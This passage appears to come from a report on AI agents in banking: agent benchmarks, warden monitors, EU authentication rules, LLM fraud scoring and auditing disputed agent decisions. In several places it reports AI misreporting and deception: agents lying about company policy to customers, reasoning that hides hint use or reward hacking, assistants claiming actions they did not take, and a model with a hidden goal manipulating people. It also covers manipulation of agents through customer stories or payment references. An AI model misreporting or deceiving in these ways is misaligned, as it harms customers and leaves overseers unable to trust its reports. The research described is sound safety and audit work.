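*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added 97 banking tasks, such as disputing a transaction, replacing a card and opening an account. The agent has to find the bank's rules in 698 documents, which also mention 51 tools that it can't use until it finds them there. The average task requires between nine and ten tool calls. *Learning on the Job* (2026) notes that software grades all but one of the tasks by fixed rules, so the scores barely depend on a model's judgment.

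The best agent, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks in a single run. With a different search tool, GPT-5.2 completed 24.7% in a single run and 13.4% four times in a row, the best result on that measure. If it had the same chance of success on every task, it would have completed only about 0.4% four times in a row, so it must have solved some tasks quite dependably and failed others nearly every time. Giving the agents the right documents raised the best single-run score only to 39.7%, so much of the difficulty lay in applying the rules.

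Most of these failures would not help a thief. Agents recommended the wrong savings account, for instance, or filed a dispute that blocked a later credit request. But Shi and colleagues attribute about 4% of the failures to agents that believed what customers told them. In one task, the bank's system shows a dispute still under review. The customer then claims that all the disputes have been approved and asks for the money, and many agents applied the credits without checking. Only a few tasks tested this, so the 4% figure does not measure how likely an agent is to believe a false claim.

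Scores have since doubled. On December 1, 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run of the banking test, with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. The best models still fail about half the tasks, though the scores measure how many tasks a model completes, not how well it resists fraud.

An agent can also make a bad decision and still produce the correct final balance. *Bank-World* (2026), a newer banking benchmark, checks for such cases, in which the agent sent money to someone not entitled to it or skipped a required approval. A bank would want to know about a skipped approval even if the payment was genuine, because the next unapproved payment may be fraudulent.

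### A second model that gives warnings

One proposed remedy is to have another model monitor the conversation. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a "warden" that reads each exchange and privately advises whoever is making the decision, but can't block anything. The paper's two experiments have different decision-makers.

In the first test, Gemini 3 Flash had a hidden goal and tried to persuade 120 people, for example, to hire the weaker candidate or to give a coding assistant access to their whole home directory. It succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. In this test a model was manipulating people, which is nearly the reverse of a customer manipulating a bank's assistant.

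The second experiment, by Wachowiak and colleagues, is closer to an authorization decision. Models played both parties in 14 scenarios, including one in which an impostor asks a gatekeeper for classified files. The persuader was the strongest of three models from one family, and the decider was the weakest. In a set of 9,408 of the study's 16,212 simulated conversations, persuaders succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden and 12.3% with one. The deciders were small models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, facing much stronger persuaders, so a bank that used a leading model as its decider might see a lower rate even without a warden.

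Even a warden no more capable than the decider cut the persuaders' success rate to 13.5%, and one as capable as the persuader cut it to 10.8%. The warden's explanations mattered more than its capability, since persuaders succeeded 23 percentage points more often when the warden could send only a fixed notice of risk. Instructing the decider to be suspicious also worked fairly well, though several wardens did better.

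Wardens have access only to the conversation, which they check for pressure, inconsistency and attempts to get around procedure. The Instagram attackers' request was polite, so a warden would have found little in it to flag.

### The cost to honest customers

The warden also made deciders more suspicious of honest requesters, whose success rate fell by 14.8 percentage points in the simulations. With human deciders it fell by 8.6 points, but some of that drop was harmless because people who refused an honest assistant access to a folder often sent it the one file it needed.

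Suppose a bank receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 come from impostors, and the simulated rates apply. The warden would prevent about 22 wrongful approvals and cause about 1,465 honest requests to be wrongly refused, or roughly 65 for each impostor it stopped. The bank should use it only if a wrongful approval costs at least 65 times as much as a wrongful refusal. A reset that lets a thief empty an account could easily meet that threshold, but a small fee waiver is unlikely to. If only one request in 1,000 came from an impostor, the ratio would be over 600.

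In general, let *q* be the share of requests that come from impostors, *a* the fall in the impostors' success rate, and *h* the fall in the honest requesters' success rate. The number of honest requests lost for each impostor stopped is:

*h*(1 − *q*) / (*aq*)

Impostors are usually rare, so even a small *h* can outweigh a large *a*. The harm from each lost request also depends on what happens next. A customer who has to enter a code loses a minute, while one the bank turns away may lose access to their money.

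Model developers have nearly eliminated a similar trade-off for requests on sensitive subjects. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 on acceptable requests of this kind, the model refused 0.01% through the developer interface and 0.49% in the company's own chat service. A model can learn to sort these requests because their wording mostly determines whether it should answer. But an owner and a thief can send identical reset requests, so without further evidence an agent can only become stricter or more lenient with both.

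Most of the attack tests cannot detect an agent that is too strict. Zhang included no honest customers, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. Nakash and colleagues removed legitimate requests from their test set and did not report how their policy reminders affected ordinary service. A bank choosing a model would need a single test that measures both how often the model gives way to impostors and how often it refuses honest customers. The test would need to include honest customers who have lost their phones or can't remember their details, because impostors imitate them.

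### Real money and repeated attackers

None of these experiments put a company's money at risk. The competition paid people for succeeding and did not penalize them for failing, whereas a real fraudster needs somewhere to send the money and may face arrest. But a successful fraudster can also earn far more than a prize and has more than a month to try.

The tests also differ in how much an attacker can learn. Zhang allowed the attacker one message. The attackers that Nakash and colleagues built could adjust within a conversation but started each new one with no memory of the last. Only the competition's participants could study their failures and try again with better attacks. Anthropic's tests suggest that a model's first reply can be a poor predictor of its behavior over a whole conversation. Through the developer interface, Claude Fable 5 answered all the single-message requests in one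 set of child safety tests harmlessly, but behaved appropriately throughout only 88% of the longer conversations. The two tests used different cases and grading, so the gap is only a rough indication.

The simulated agents also met each customer for the first time, so they could not count repeated attempts as a bank can.

A success rate counts a waived fee and an emptied account equally. An agent that gives way on 20% of requests to waive a $30 fee loses an average of $6 per attempt. One that gives way on 1% of attempts to reset accounts holding $5,000 exposes an average of $50 per attempt, even though it would score 20 times better on a benchmark.

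## Step-up checks and fraud alerts: deciding how much proof to ask for

Banks have long weighed errors by the money at stake when they decide how much proof to ask for. Their usual method is risk-based authentication, in which the requester has to give more proof the more the request resembles fraud.

### From signals to a decision

The risk score estimates how likely a request is to be fraudulent. It is based on signals such as whether the device has logged in to this account before, where the device appears to be, whether the customer has paid this recipient in the past, and whether the amount and timing fit the customer's habits. The bank makes the authorization decision by comparing the score with two thresholds. If the score is below the lower threshold, the bank allows the payment. If it is above the upper one, the bank blocks the payment or holds it for an analyst. If it falls between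 the two, the bank requires a step-up check.

The thresholds are deterministic policy, so a bank can make them stricter without retraining the scoring model. The quality of the signals still limits the quality of the decision. The Instagram attackers faked their location with a VPN, but a thief would find it much harder to fake two years of payments to the same recipient.

A language model can produce the score, add a signal drawn from a conversation with the customer, or review another model's alerts. In any of these roles, text the requester controls may change how much proof the bank demands.

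### The European exemption for low-risk payments

In the European Union, the law sets part of this policy. Payment firms must normally apply strong customer authentication, a legally defined form of two-factor authentication. Article 18 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets a firm skip this for low-risk remote electronic payments. The largest payment a firm may exempt depends on its fraud rate, the value of its fraudulent payments divided by the value of all its payments of that type.

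| Payments of up to | Highest fraud rate, cards | Highest fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Under these ceilings, which the European Commission set in an annex, a firm with a card fraud rate of 0.05% can exempt card payments of up to €250. A firm with the same rate for credit transfers couldn't use the exemption at all. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed in a published answer that the rate must cover every payment of the same type, both those the firm exempted and those that went through strong authentication.

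The firm must also analyze each payment in real time and find none of six warning signs: abnormal spending or behavior by the payer, unusual information about the device or software, malware in the authentication session, a known fraud scenario, an abnormal location for the payer, or a high-risk location for the payee. It must then give each payment a risk score based on at least the customer's past spending, the payment histories of the firm's customers, and any abnormal pattern in the payment. If the firm supplied the device or software, the score must also reflect the locations of the payer and payee.

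Any one of the six signs rules out the exemption, however good the score. A language model could weaken this safeguard. For example, a customer might tell the bank's assistant that the unfamiliar phone is a birthday present. If the model then recorded the device as normal, it would remove a legal bar because of a statement that a thief could also make. A rule based directly on the device record would keep the bar in place, though an honest customer would have to enter a code.

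The fraud ceilings would eventually reveal a model that let too much fraud through, and they leave little room for error. A firm that handles €1 billion in credit transfers over the measuring period can have at most €50,000 of fraud if it wants to exempt transfers of up to €500. If it already has €40,000 of fraud, another 21 thefts of €500 would put it over the limit.

### What the new EU payments regulation would change

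The EU's new Payment Services Regulation, which is not yet law, would keep the exemption in some form. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on October 29, 2026, by 27 votes to 0. A committee of the European Parliament approved the regulation on December 1, and the full Parliament is listed to vote on December 14, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). Most of the rules would apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, which would be late 2028 at the earliest.

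The Council of the European Union's April 2026 compromise text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), leaves the conditions for a low-risk payment to the EBA. The EBA would have a year after the regulation enters into force to draft them, along with standards for firms' models, fraud-rate calculations, and audits. The current ceilings and warning signs could therefore change.

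The text already includes other changes. The payer's firm would have to monitor each payment before carrying it out, and the recipient's firm would have to do so before releasing the money. If the payer's firm could not show the payer that both had done this, it would have to refund the payment, unless the payer had acted fraudulently. Strong authentication would also be required to change a password or contact details online or to raise a spending limit. For a payment account, this would cover the kind of email address change that was central to the Instagram attacks. According to The Portugal Brief, a raised limit would take effect only after a delay, four hours by default, giving a customer under pressure from a scammer time to reconsider.

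The text also limits the data that the payer's firm may use for monitoring to information on the payer, the account, the transaction, the session, the device and the payee, plus whatever other firms have shared. This list does not mention what a customer says in a chat, although "information on the payer" may be broad enough to include it. A bank that fed chat transcripts into its fraud score would be taking a legal risk until the EBA or a court settled the point.

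Firms would not have to use an exemption and could always require strong authentication for a payment. A bank's model could therefore add this check whenever it detected a risk, but remove it only where an exemption applied.

### When a step-up is worth its cost

Where the law leaves the choice to the bank, it can compare the cost of a step-up with the loss it would prevent. Let *p* be the probability of fraud, *A* the amount of the payment, and *c* the cost of the step-up in effort and lost custom. If the step-up always stops the fraud, it is worth making when:

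*p* × *A* > *c*

If asking for more proof costs £1.50, the break-even probability of fraud on a £2,000 payment is 0.075%. The bank should ask if it estimates the probability at 0.4%, because the expected loss is £8, but not if it estimates 0.05%, because the expected loss is only £1. The payment is well above the European exemption's limits, so an EU customer would already have gone through strong authentication. The step-up would be a further check, such as a call to the number on file.

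A requester whose story lowers the model's estimate from 0.4% to 0.05% avoids the check without having to persuade the model to approve anything. The fixed rule acts on the model's error, just as it would if a model had wrongly filled in an "identity verified" field.

Under probability theory, a story should change the odds of fraud in proportion to how often thieves tell it compared with honest customers. Lowering the estimate from 0.4% to 0.05% is justified only if honest customers tell the story about eight times as often as thieves do. That may be true when the bank first installs the model. Once thieves learn that the story works, they will all tell it, because doing so takes no effort, and the estimate should then stay near 0.4%. A verified fact is more reliable. If the bank's own records show a year of payments to the same builder, a thief can't have created them that morning.

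The rule also needs calibrated estimates, meaning that about four in every 1,000 payments scored at 0.4% should turn out to be fraudulent. A model can rank payments correctly even if all its probabilities are an eighth of what they should be, and the bank would then skip step-up checks it should have made. Calibration is hard to check because fraud is rare. Of 10,000 payments scored at 0.05%, about five should be fraudulent, but chance could easily make that two or nine. A bank that changed its language model or prompt would have to collect this evidence again.

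### Why most alerts are false

Fraud detectors have the same problem with false alarms as filters for payment references, because fraud is rare. Let *f* be the share of payments that are fraudulent, *d* the share of frauds the detector catches, and *a* the share of genuine payments it flags by mistake. The share of flagged payments that are really fraudulent is:

*df* / (*df* + *a*(1 − *f*))

If one in every 1,000 payments is fraudulent, and a detector catches 90% of fraud but also flags 2% of genuine payments, only about 4% of the payments it flags are fraudulent. Out of 100,000 payments, it flags 90 of the 100 fraudulent ones and 1,998 genuine ones. Raising detection to 99% increases the fraudulent share of flagged payments only to 4.7%. Cutting false alarms to 0.2% instead increases it to 31%.

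Alerts can be useful even when only a small share of them are fraud, because a score far too low to justify a block can still justify a step-up. At £1.50 each, step-ups on all 2,088 flagged payments would cost £3,132, or about £35 for each fraud caught. Blocking the same payments would refuse almost 2,000 honest requests.

Analysts spending five minutes on each of these 2,088 alerts would need 174 hours, so banks have good reason to want a language model to triage them. Suppose the model closes 90% of the false alarms but also 10% of the real frauds. The analysts would be left with about 281 alerts and 23 hours of work, and 29% of those alerts would be real frauds. But nine thefts that the detector had flagged would go through. The language model would be the decision point for those payments, and a thief who could influence its output, for instance through a payment reference, could cause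 it to close more alerts about real frauds.

### Language models against conventional scoring

Most conventional fraud scoring uses tree-based models such as CatBoost and XGBoost, which combine many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by earlier ones. *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026) attributes their popularity to their strong performance and their speed on large volumes of payments.

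*Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (2025) found that language models given a single transaction to classify did substantially worse than TabM, a neural network designed for tables of data. The language models improved when the prompt included only the most informative fields, along with similar past transactions.

*SR-Fraud* (2026) measures how much difference context makes. It compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a CatBoost model left unchanged during the test. Precision is the share of flagged payments that were fraudulent, recall is the share of frauds that the model flagged, and F1 combines the two. Dollar-weighted recall is the share of stolen money that was in flagged payments.

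| Sonnet 4.6 compared with CatBoost, in points | Single transaction | With recent history |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | −8.0 | −0.9 |
| Recall | −21.6 | +5.0 |
| F1 | −17.5 | +1.8 |
| Dollar-weighted recall | −35.7 | −7.6 |

When given the customer's recent history, the language model caught more frauds than CatBoost but less of the stolen money, so it must have missed some of the larger thefts. Its F1 score was slightly higher, but a bank that cared about losses would probably have preferred CatBoost. Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern of improvement. Newer, stronger models are now available and may do better.

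The full *SR-Fraud* system did improve on this. After the true outcomes became known, a language model proposed new rules, and the system tested each against settled cases before adopting it. Dollar-weighted recall was 19.3 points higher than with the paper's Sonnet 4.6 decision agent, while the share of payments blocked rose only from 5.97% to 6.08%. For customers with at least one earlier transaction, the system also caught significantly more fraud than a CatBoost model that the researchers retrained periodically. These gains came from a design that used evidence the requester couldn't edit to decide whether to adopt the model's suggestions.

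*Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2026) argues that language models could adapt to new kinds of fraud from a few examples, whereas conventional models need retraining on large sets of labeled cases. That would be an advantage, since fraudsters change their methods when a bank blocks them, but it has to be weighed against cost and speed. If a language model's review cost one penny, reviewing 10 million payments a day would cost £100,000. Reviewing only the 2% or so that a cheaper model had flagged would cost about £2,000. Those alerts can also wait a few seconds for an answer, which may be too long for a customer at a checkout. None of the four measures in the table tests calibration either, because each depends only on which payments a model flags.

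A more modest use of language models is to explain risk scores to analysts. In *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences*, deterministic tools find past transactions similar to the one under review, and a language model explains why the transactions' scores differ. A deterministic validator checks the explanation against the recorded evidence before the analyst sees it. This check can catch invented reasons, but it would still pass a faithful explanation of a wrong score.

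### Customers coached by scammers

Language models have their clearest advantage in scams where the real customer makes the payment. The customer is at home using their own phone, so the device and location signals look normal. They pass every identity check while a scammer on another line tells them what to do. The customer may mention to the bank's assistant that "the security team" wants the money moved to a safe account. A conventional fraud score has no field for that remark, but a language model can recognize the scam from it.

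Customers making ordinary payments rarely say anything like this. If victims say it 200 times as often, an estimated fraud risk of 0.05% should rise to about 9%, and the expected loss on a £2,000 payment should rise from £1 to about £180. An innocent explanation deserves far less weight, because scammers tell their victims what to say if the bank asks. A designer can therefore let the conversation increase the proof required but never reduce it. A stranger could abuse this by planting alarming text to trigger needless checks, but these do much less harm than a stolen payment.

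Recognizing the scam helps only if the bank's response can stop it. A coached customer will enter a one-time code because the scammer has told them to. If a code stops only 10% of these scams, asking for one on a £2,000 payment with a 0.4% probability of fraud saves an expected 80p, less than the £1.50 it costs. A delay, or a call from an employee who asks who else is on the line, would probably stop more of them. The new EU regulation would give banks a financial reason to try these measures, since they would have to refund most customers deceived by someone posing as their bank.

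A test of such a model needs honest conversations that look suspicious. *Joint Detection of Fraud and Concept Drift in Online Conversations* (2025) tests ten language models and several conventional classifiers on whether they can detect a change in a conversation's direction and judge whether it is fraudulent or genuine. The test marks the change at the first request for personal information. Without the genuine changes, a model could score well by treating every such request as a scam. The equivalent at a bank would be a customer who mentions scams because they have just read a warning about them.

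### Wrongful blocks

Banks learn much less about the honest payments they block than about the frauds they miss. A customer who loses money usually complains, which gives the bank a labeled example of its mistake. When it blocks a payment, the bank may never find out whether the payment was genuine. *SR-Fraud* has to use a conservative stand-in for these missing outcomes, and the paper links its large gain in dollar-weighted recall to this imbalance. A system that learns from such records will tend to become stricter, because only its lenient mistakes are visible.

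The block rate of about 6% in that experiment would also be far too high for a bank with fraud in one of every 1,000 payments. Even if the bank caught every fraud, more than 98% of the payments it blocked would be genuine.

One remedy is to prefer step-up checks to blocks. A customer who passes a check has usually shown that the payment was genuine, and the main exception is a customer coached by a fraudster. A bank can also release a random sample of small payments it would otherwise block. Releasing 1,000 flagged payments of £20 would cost about £860 if 4.3% of them were fraudulent, and would let the bank measure its false alarms directly.

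Public statistics may not fill the gap, because the text from the Council of the European Union would require firms to report refunded frauds and refused refunds but does not list genuine payments that a firm stopped. Firms would also have to share data on customers they had objective reasons to suspect, so a false alarm at one bank could make another bank suspect the same customer. The text forbids a firm to end a customer relationship solely because of such a report without first assessing it. Whatever legal rights customers have when a payment is refused, a complaint may be resolved too late to save a house purchase or pay the rent on time.

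### Unequal treatment

One group of customers can have a much higher false-alarm rate than the rest without changing the average much. If 5% of customers face a false-alarm rate of 6% and everyone else faces 2%, the overall rate is only 2.2%, so a bank that tracked only the overall rate would see little sign of the problem.

Conventional signals can produce such differences. Someone who sends money to relatives in a country that the bank considers high-risk may trigger alerts every month. Software that learns how a customer usually types may misread someone who has a tremor or has just started using a screen reader. The step-up itself can also be harder for some people, such as a deaf customer whom the bank phones. The new EU regulation would require firms to offer every customer, including those with disabilities or few digital skills, at least one free method of strong authentication suited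 to their situation. Firms could not insist on a smartphone unless the customer had agreed to an app-only service. These rules would help customers pass a check but would not limit how often they faced one.

A language model adds the customer's wording to the signals used to decide how much proof to ask for. It could mistake an unfamiliar dialect, a second-language error or a halting transcript from someone with a speech impairment for evasiveness or a rehearsed script. It might also react to a name. These effects would come from the model's training, so a bank can't find them by reading its rules. It can test for them by taking real requests, changing only the dialect, the name or the mention of a disability, and comparing how often the model requires more proof.

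Such a test would need about 3,800 requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between step-up rates of 2% and 3%, though comparing two versions of the same request would reduce the number. Removing names before the model reads the text, as Wells Fargo does, should prevent the model from reacting to them, but a filter can't remove dialect, because it is in the words the model has to read.

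## Reconstructing a disputed decision from the records

Testing for unequal treatment involves comparing thousands of requests, but a customer who has lost money will ask about a single request. Whether the bank can answer depends on what it stored when it made the decision.

Suppose a bank's chat assistant resets the login on an account at 21:14 on March 3, and £4,300 leaves the account within the hour. On May 20, the account holder complains that a thief requested the reset. An investigator at the bank has to find out why the reset went through.

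### If a policy engine decided

The investigator opens the decision record and finds the inputs: a device new to the account, a one-time code the requester returned correctly, and a phone number on file that last changed nine days earlier. Version 14 of the rules, then in force, allowed a reset from a new device if the requester returned a code sent to the number on file and that number had been on file for at least seven days. The engine returned "allow". Running version 14 on the same inputs in May gives the same result, and would in three years.

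The replay proves that the engine followed its rules, but the reset may still have been wrong. The phone number looks like the weak point, so the investigator asks who changed it on February 22. The investigator can also use the replay to test a fix. With the minimum age raised to ten days, the engine refuses the reset.

All of this requires the bank to have stored the actual values. A replay that looked up the number's age again in May would get 87 days, not its age in March.

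### If the language model decided

Now suppose the model decided the request. The requester wrote that their phone had been stolen on holiday, gave the account holder's date of birth and named a recent payment. The model called the reset tool and added the note "identity confirmed through account knowledge".

The inputs are harder to recover because they include everything in the model's context: the bank's instructions, the conversation, any account data the application fetched, and the results of earlier tool calls. An ordinary chat log holds only the conversation. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a company blog post, describes reviews in which the logging had worked correctly, but nobody could tell what the model had seen, why it picked a tool, or whose authority it acted under. Darinor recommends capturing the context in the harness, because that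 software assembles the model's input and runs its tool calls.

The company that hosts the model may have a copy, but only briefly. Darinor gives the default retention period for OpenAI's developer interface as 30 days, or zero for customers on zero-retention terms. In this dispute, a copy kept for 30 days would have expired on April 2, seven weeks before the complaint.

For a language model, the nearest equivalent to a rule version is the exact model version together with the instructions, the list of tools and the settings. Darinor suggests storing a hash of this configuration, a short string calculated from it that changes if any part of it changes. A hash can show that two configurations match, but nobody can recover the instructions from it, so the bank has to keep those as well.

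The result is the easiest item to recover, because the tool call names the account and the action, and the account system has its own log of the reset. With these three items, the investigator can try to replay the decision.

### Why a replay may differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each time, it calculates a probability for every possible token and normally picks one at random, choosing likelier tokens more often. Developers can set the "temperature", which controls this randomness, to zero so that the model always picks the likeliest token. The same input should then produce the same output, but on most hosted services it sometimes doesn't.

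Rounding is part of the reason. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds back to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still leaves 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. A language model performs billions of such additions for each token.

Rounding errors vary only if the computer adds the numbers in a different order. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced the changes in order to batch size. A hosting service processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up the additions. In the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the main cause is that "the load (and thus batch-size)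 nondeterministically varies". The assistant's answer at 21:14 could therefore have depended, very slightly, on how many other customers were using the service.

Horace He and colleagues asked one model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City, and the answers kept diverging from there. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 responses matched. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a vendor's page that repeats these counts, reports that full determinism adds about 34% overhead. A bank could accept that overhead if it runs an openly available model on its own machines, but a bank that rents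 a model usually has to accept whatever its supplier offers.

The Feynman answers also indicate which decisions are at risk of changing on replay. When one token is far more probable than the rest, rounding can't change the choice, so most replays will probably match the original. But if "reset the login" and "ask for a code" are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Disputed approvals probably include a disproportionate number of these near-ties.

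A single replay is therefore weak evidence, but the investigator can run many. If 190 of 200 replays grant the reset, the original approval was not a rare error, and other thieves could get the same result with the same story. If none of 300 replays grants it, the 3/*n* rule used for the payment tests puts the approval rate below about 1%. In that case, the record may be incomplete or the model may have changed. The model may also have made a rare error, since disputes bring such errors to light.

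The investigator can also delete the sentence about the stolen phone and run the request another 200 times. A fall from 190 approvals to 20 would be good evidence that the decision depended on that sentence. If either of two statements was enough for approval, however, deleting only one would change nothing, so the investigator would have to try deleting both together.

None of this works once the model is unavailable. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer interface in July 2025, less than five months after releasing it. A supplier can also point a general model name at a newer version, or change the filters around the model, while the bank's own code stays the same. The bank has no copy of its own to use instead unless the model is openly available. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that a bank may never receive the code, data or methodology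 behind a vendor's product, a version of this problem that predates language models.

### The model's own explanation

If the investigator asks the assistant in May why it granted the reset in March, the model has no memory of the decision to draw on. It generates a plausible explanation from the transcript, which the investigator could also write without the model.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so reasoning stored on March 3 at least dates from the time of the decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far such reasoning can be trusted. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. If a model changed its answer to the hinted one, the hint had almost certainly caused the change, and the researchers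 checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

In a second experiment, researchers trained models in settings where exploiting a flaw in the scoring earned rewards. The models learned to use the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

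Later in 2025, the evaluation group METR found that this conclusion was too pessimistic for harder problems. When a hint was too complicated for a model to use without working through it in writing, the reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used it. The reasoning may therefore be fair evidence of how an assistant added up a disputed bill. A confident tone or a sad story can affect a decision without being worked through, so its influence is closer to that of the professor's remark. The note on the March 3 reset could be accurate and still leave out what decided the outcome.

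The reasons a model gives can be false as well as incomplete. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer service agents in 112 cases, such as refunds, billing disputes and insurance claims. In 64 cases, the company's policy and the customer's record showed that the customer was owed something. Before each conversation, the researchers asked the model a neutral question to check whether it could identify this. They then gave it a business reason to refuse, without telling it to lie, and counted false claims only where it had answered the question correctly.

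Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made a false claim in about 53% of cases, and the average for all 18 models was about 24%. In every area except debt collection, more than 80% of the lies misstated the company's policy. That count includes lies from a separate test in which the researchers did order the model to deceive. An investigator who finds "our policy does not allow this" in a transcript should therefore look up the policy.

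The experiment tested what agents tell simulated customers, not what they later tell an investigator, and the incentive was to refuse people rather than let a thief in. But it shows that a model can have the right answer and still state a wrong one when its instructions reward that. Instructions to resolve chats quickly give an assistant a comparable incentive to write "identity confirmed".

Examining a model's internal activity can't yet substitute for records. In a small pilot, the same researchers used a technique that translates this activity into words. In both models they examined, the signal that the customer was entitled to the benefit was weaker at the moment of decision when the model was instructed to deny it. The researchers warn against reading this as a measure of belief. A bank that rents a model also usually can't see its internal activity.

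### Whether human staff explain themselves better

One could reply that bank employees give unreliable reasons too. In a well-known case reported by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977, shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings strongly favored the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position had influenced them when the researchers asked. The setup was much like Anthropic's, and the shoppers did no better than the models.

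The reply works against anyone who would accept an employee's account while rejecting a model's, but it doesn't make the model's account reliable. Investigators can also draw on different evidence for each. An employee remembers some of the call and can describe what was on the screen. A colleague can contradict them, and they may face consequences for lying. But an investigator can't rerun the employee's decision. With a complete record and a model that is still available, they can repeat the call from 21:14 on March 3 200 times without the story about the phone, and so may get better evidence about the cause of the model's decision than about a person's.

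Well-run institutions have never relied much on staff explanations. A bank requires an employee to enter the code the customer read out, so that a reviewer can check the code instead of the employee's impression. Clorox bases its allegations against Cognizant on recordings of the calls. The same practice would work for a model, with reviewers checking the records rather than the model's explanation.

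### What to put in a decision record

The table shows a record that would let the investigator answer the complaint. It extends Darinor's list by separating verified facts from the requester's claims.

| Field | What the bank stores | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Action, account, time, channel, session and how the requester had logged in | What someone asked for, and through which session |
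| Verified facts | Each value, the system it came from and when the software read it | What the bank knew at that moment |
| Claims | What the requester said, marked as unverified | Whether a claim stood in for a fact |
| Model context | The complete input, with the origin of each part | What could have influenced the model, including a stranger's text |
| Model configuration | Exact version, instructions, tools, settings and their hash | Whether a replay uses the same system |
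| Rules | Version, and the result of each rule | Which check passed, failed or never ran |
| Tool call | The call as the model sent it, and the credential it used | Whose authority the action relied on |
| Approval | Who approved the action, and what their screen displayed | Whether a person saw the real details |
| Outcome | The change as the account system recorded it | What happened, whatever the chat claimed |
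| Stated reason | The model's reasoning or note, labeled as its own account | Where to start looking for a cause |

Every field except the last, the stated reason, is evidence of what happened. The stated reason and the results of any replays belong in the explanation of why it happened. The bank must never store a stated reason, such as the model's note "identity confirmed", among the verified facts, where someone could mistake it for proof.

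The outcome field needs the same care, because an assistant can tell a customer that it has cancelled a payment when it hasn't. The researchers who studied deception ran into this problem in their test, and took each result from the simulated company's database instead of the conversation.

For the March 3 reset, the record would show that the requester gave a matching date of birth and correctly named a payment, but it would contain no evidence that they had anything belonging to the account holder. No rule required a code. These facts are enough to explain how a thief could get in, and the bank can act on them without learning why the model approved the request. Any legal right the customer has to an explanation is a separate matter.

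The agent must not be able to edit the record, or a manipulated model could remove evidence of what it did. Darinor recommends storage that the agent can't rewrite. At 50 kilobytes a record, 20,000 resets would take up a manageable one gigabyte a day. Privacy is the harder constraint. Each record may hold a customer's payments and private messages, so the bank has to limit who can read the records and delete them on schedule. It should keep them at least until customers can no longer dispute a transaction, and 30 days is too short for that.

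### What supervisors expect

For 15 years, the main US guidance on the risks of bank models was a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it. The new text covers statistical models and conventional machine learning. A footnote excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, meaning systems that act with some autonomy. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains the exclusion by calling both "novel and rapidly evolving".

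The definition of a model also excludes deterministic rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it. If a bank handles resets with a fraud score, a policy engine and a language model, the guidance therefore applies only to the score. Excluding the policy engine makes sense because anyone can read its rules. The language model is harder to inspect than the score, but it is out of scope because the agencies were not ready to write about it.

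The Federal Reserve still expects a bank's own risk management to determine the controls for tools that the guidance excludes. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. Even for the models it covers, the guidance has only two sentences on documentation, and they concern the upkeep of a model, not the evidence behind one customer's reset.

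The agencies also planned a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) reports that by June, US regulators were privately asking banks how they used the technology but had not yet prescribed anything. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes an OCC report that lists "lack of explainability" among the problems of more advanced AI.

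The OCC (2026) closed part of the gap on November 4, when it gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence" after a recent executive order. The framework covers payments, fraud detection and customer service, and "Documentation & Auditability" is one of its 16 components. It ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure rather than to technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By that reasoning, an assistant that can reset logins deserves close attention even if its model is simple.

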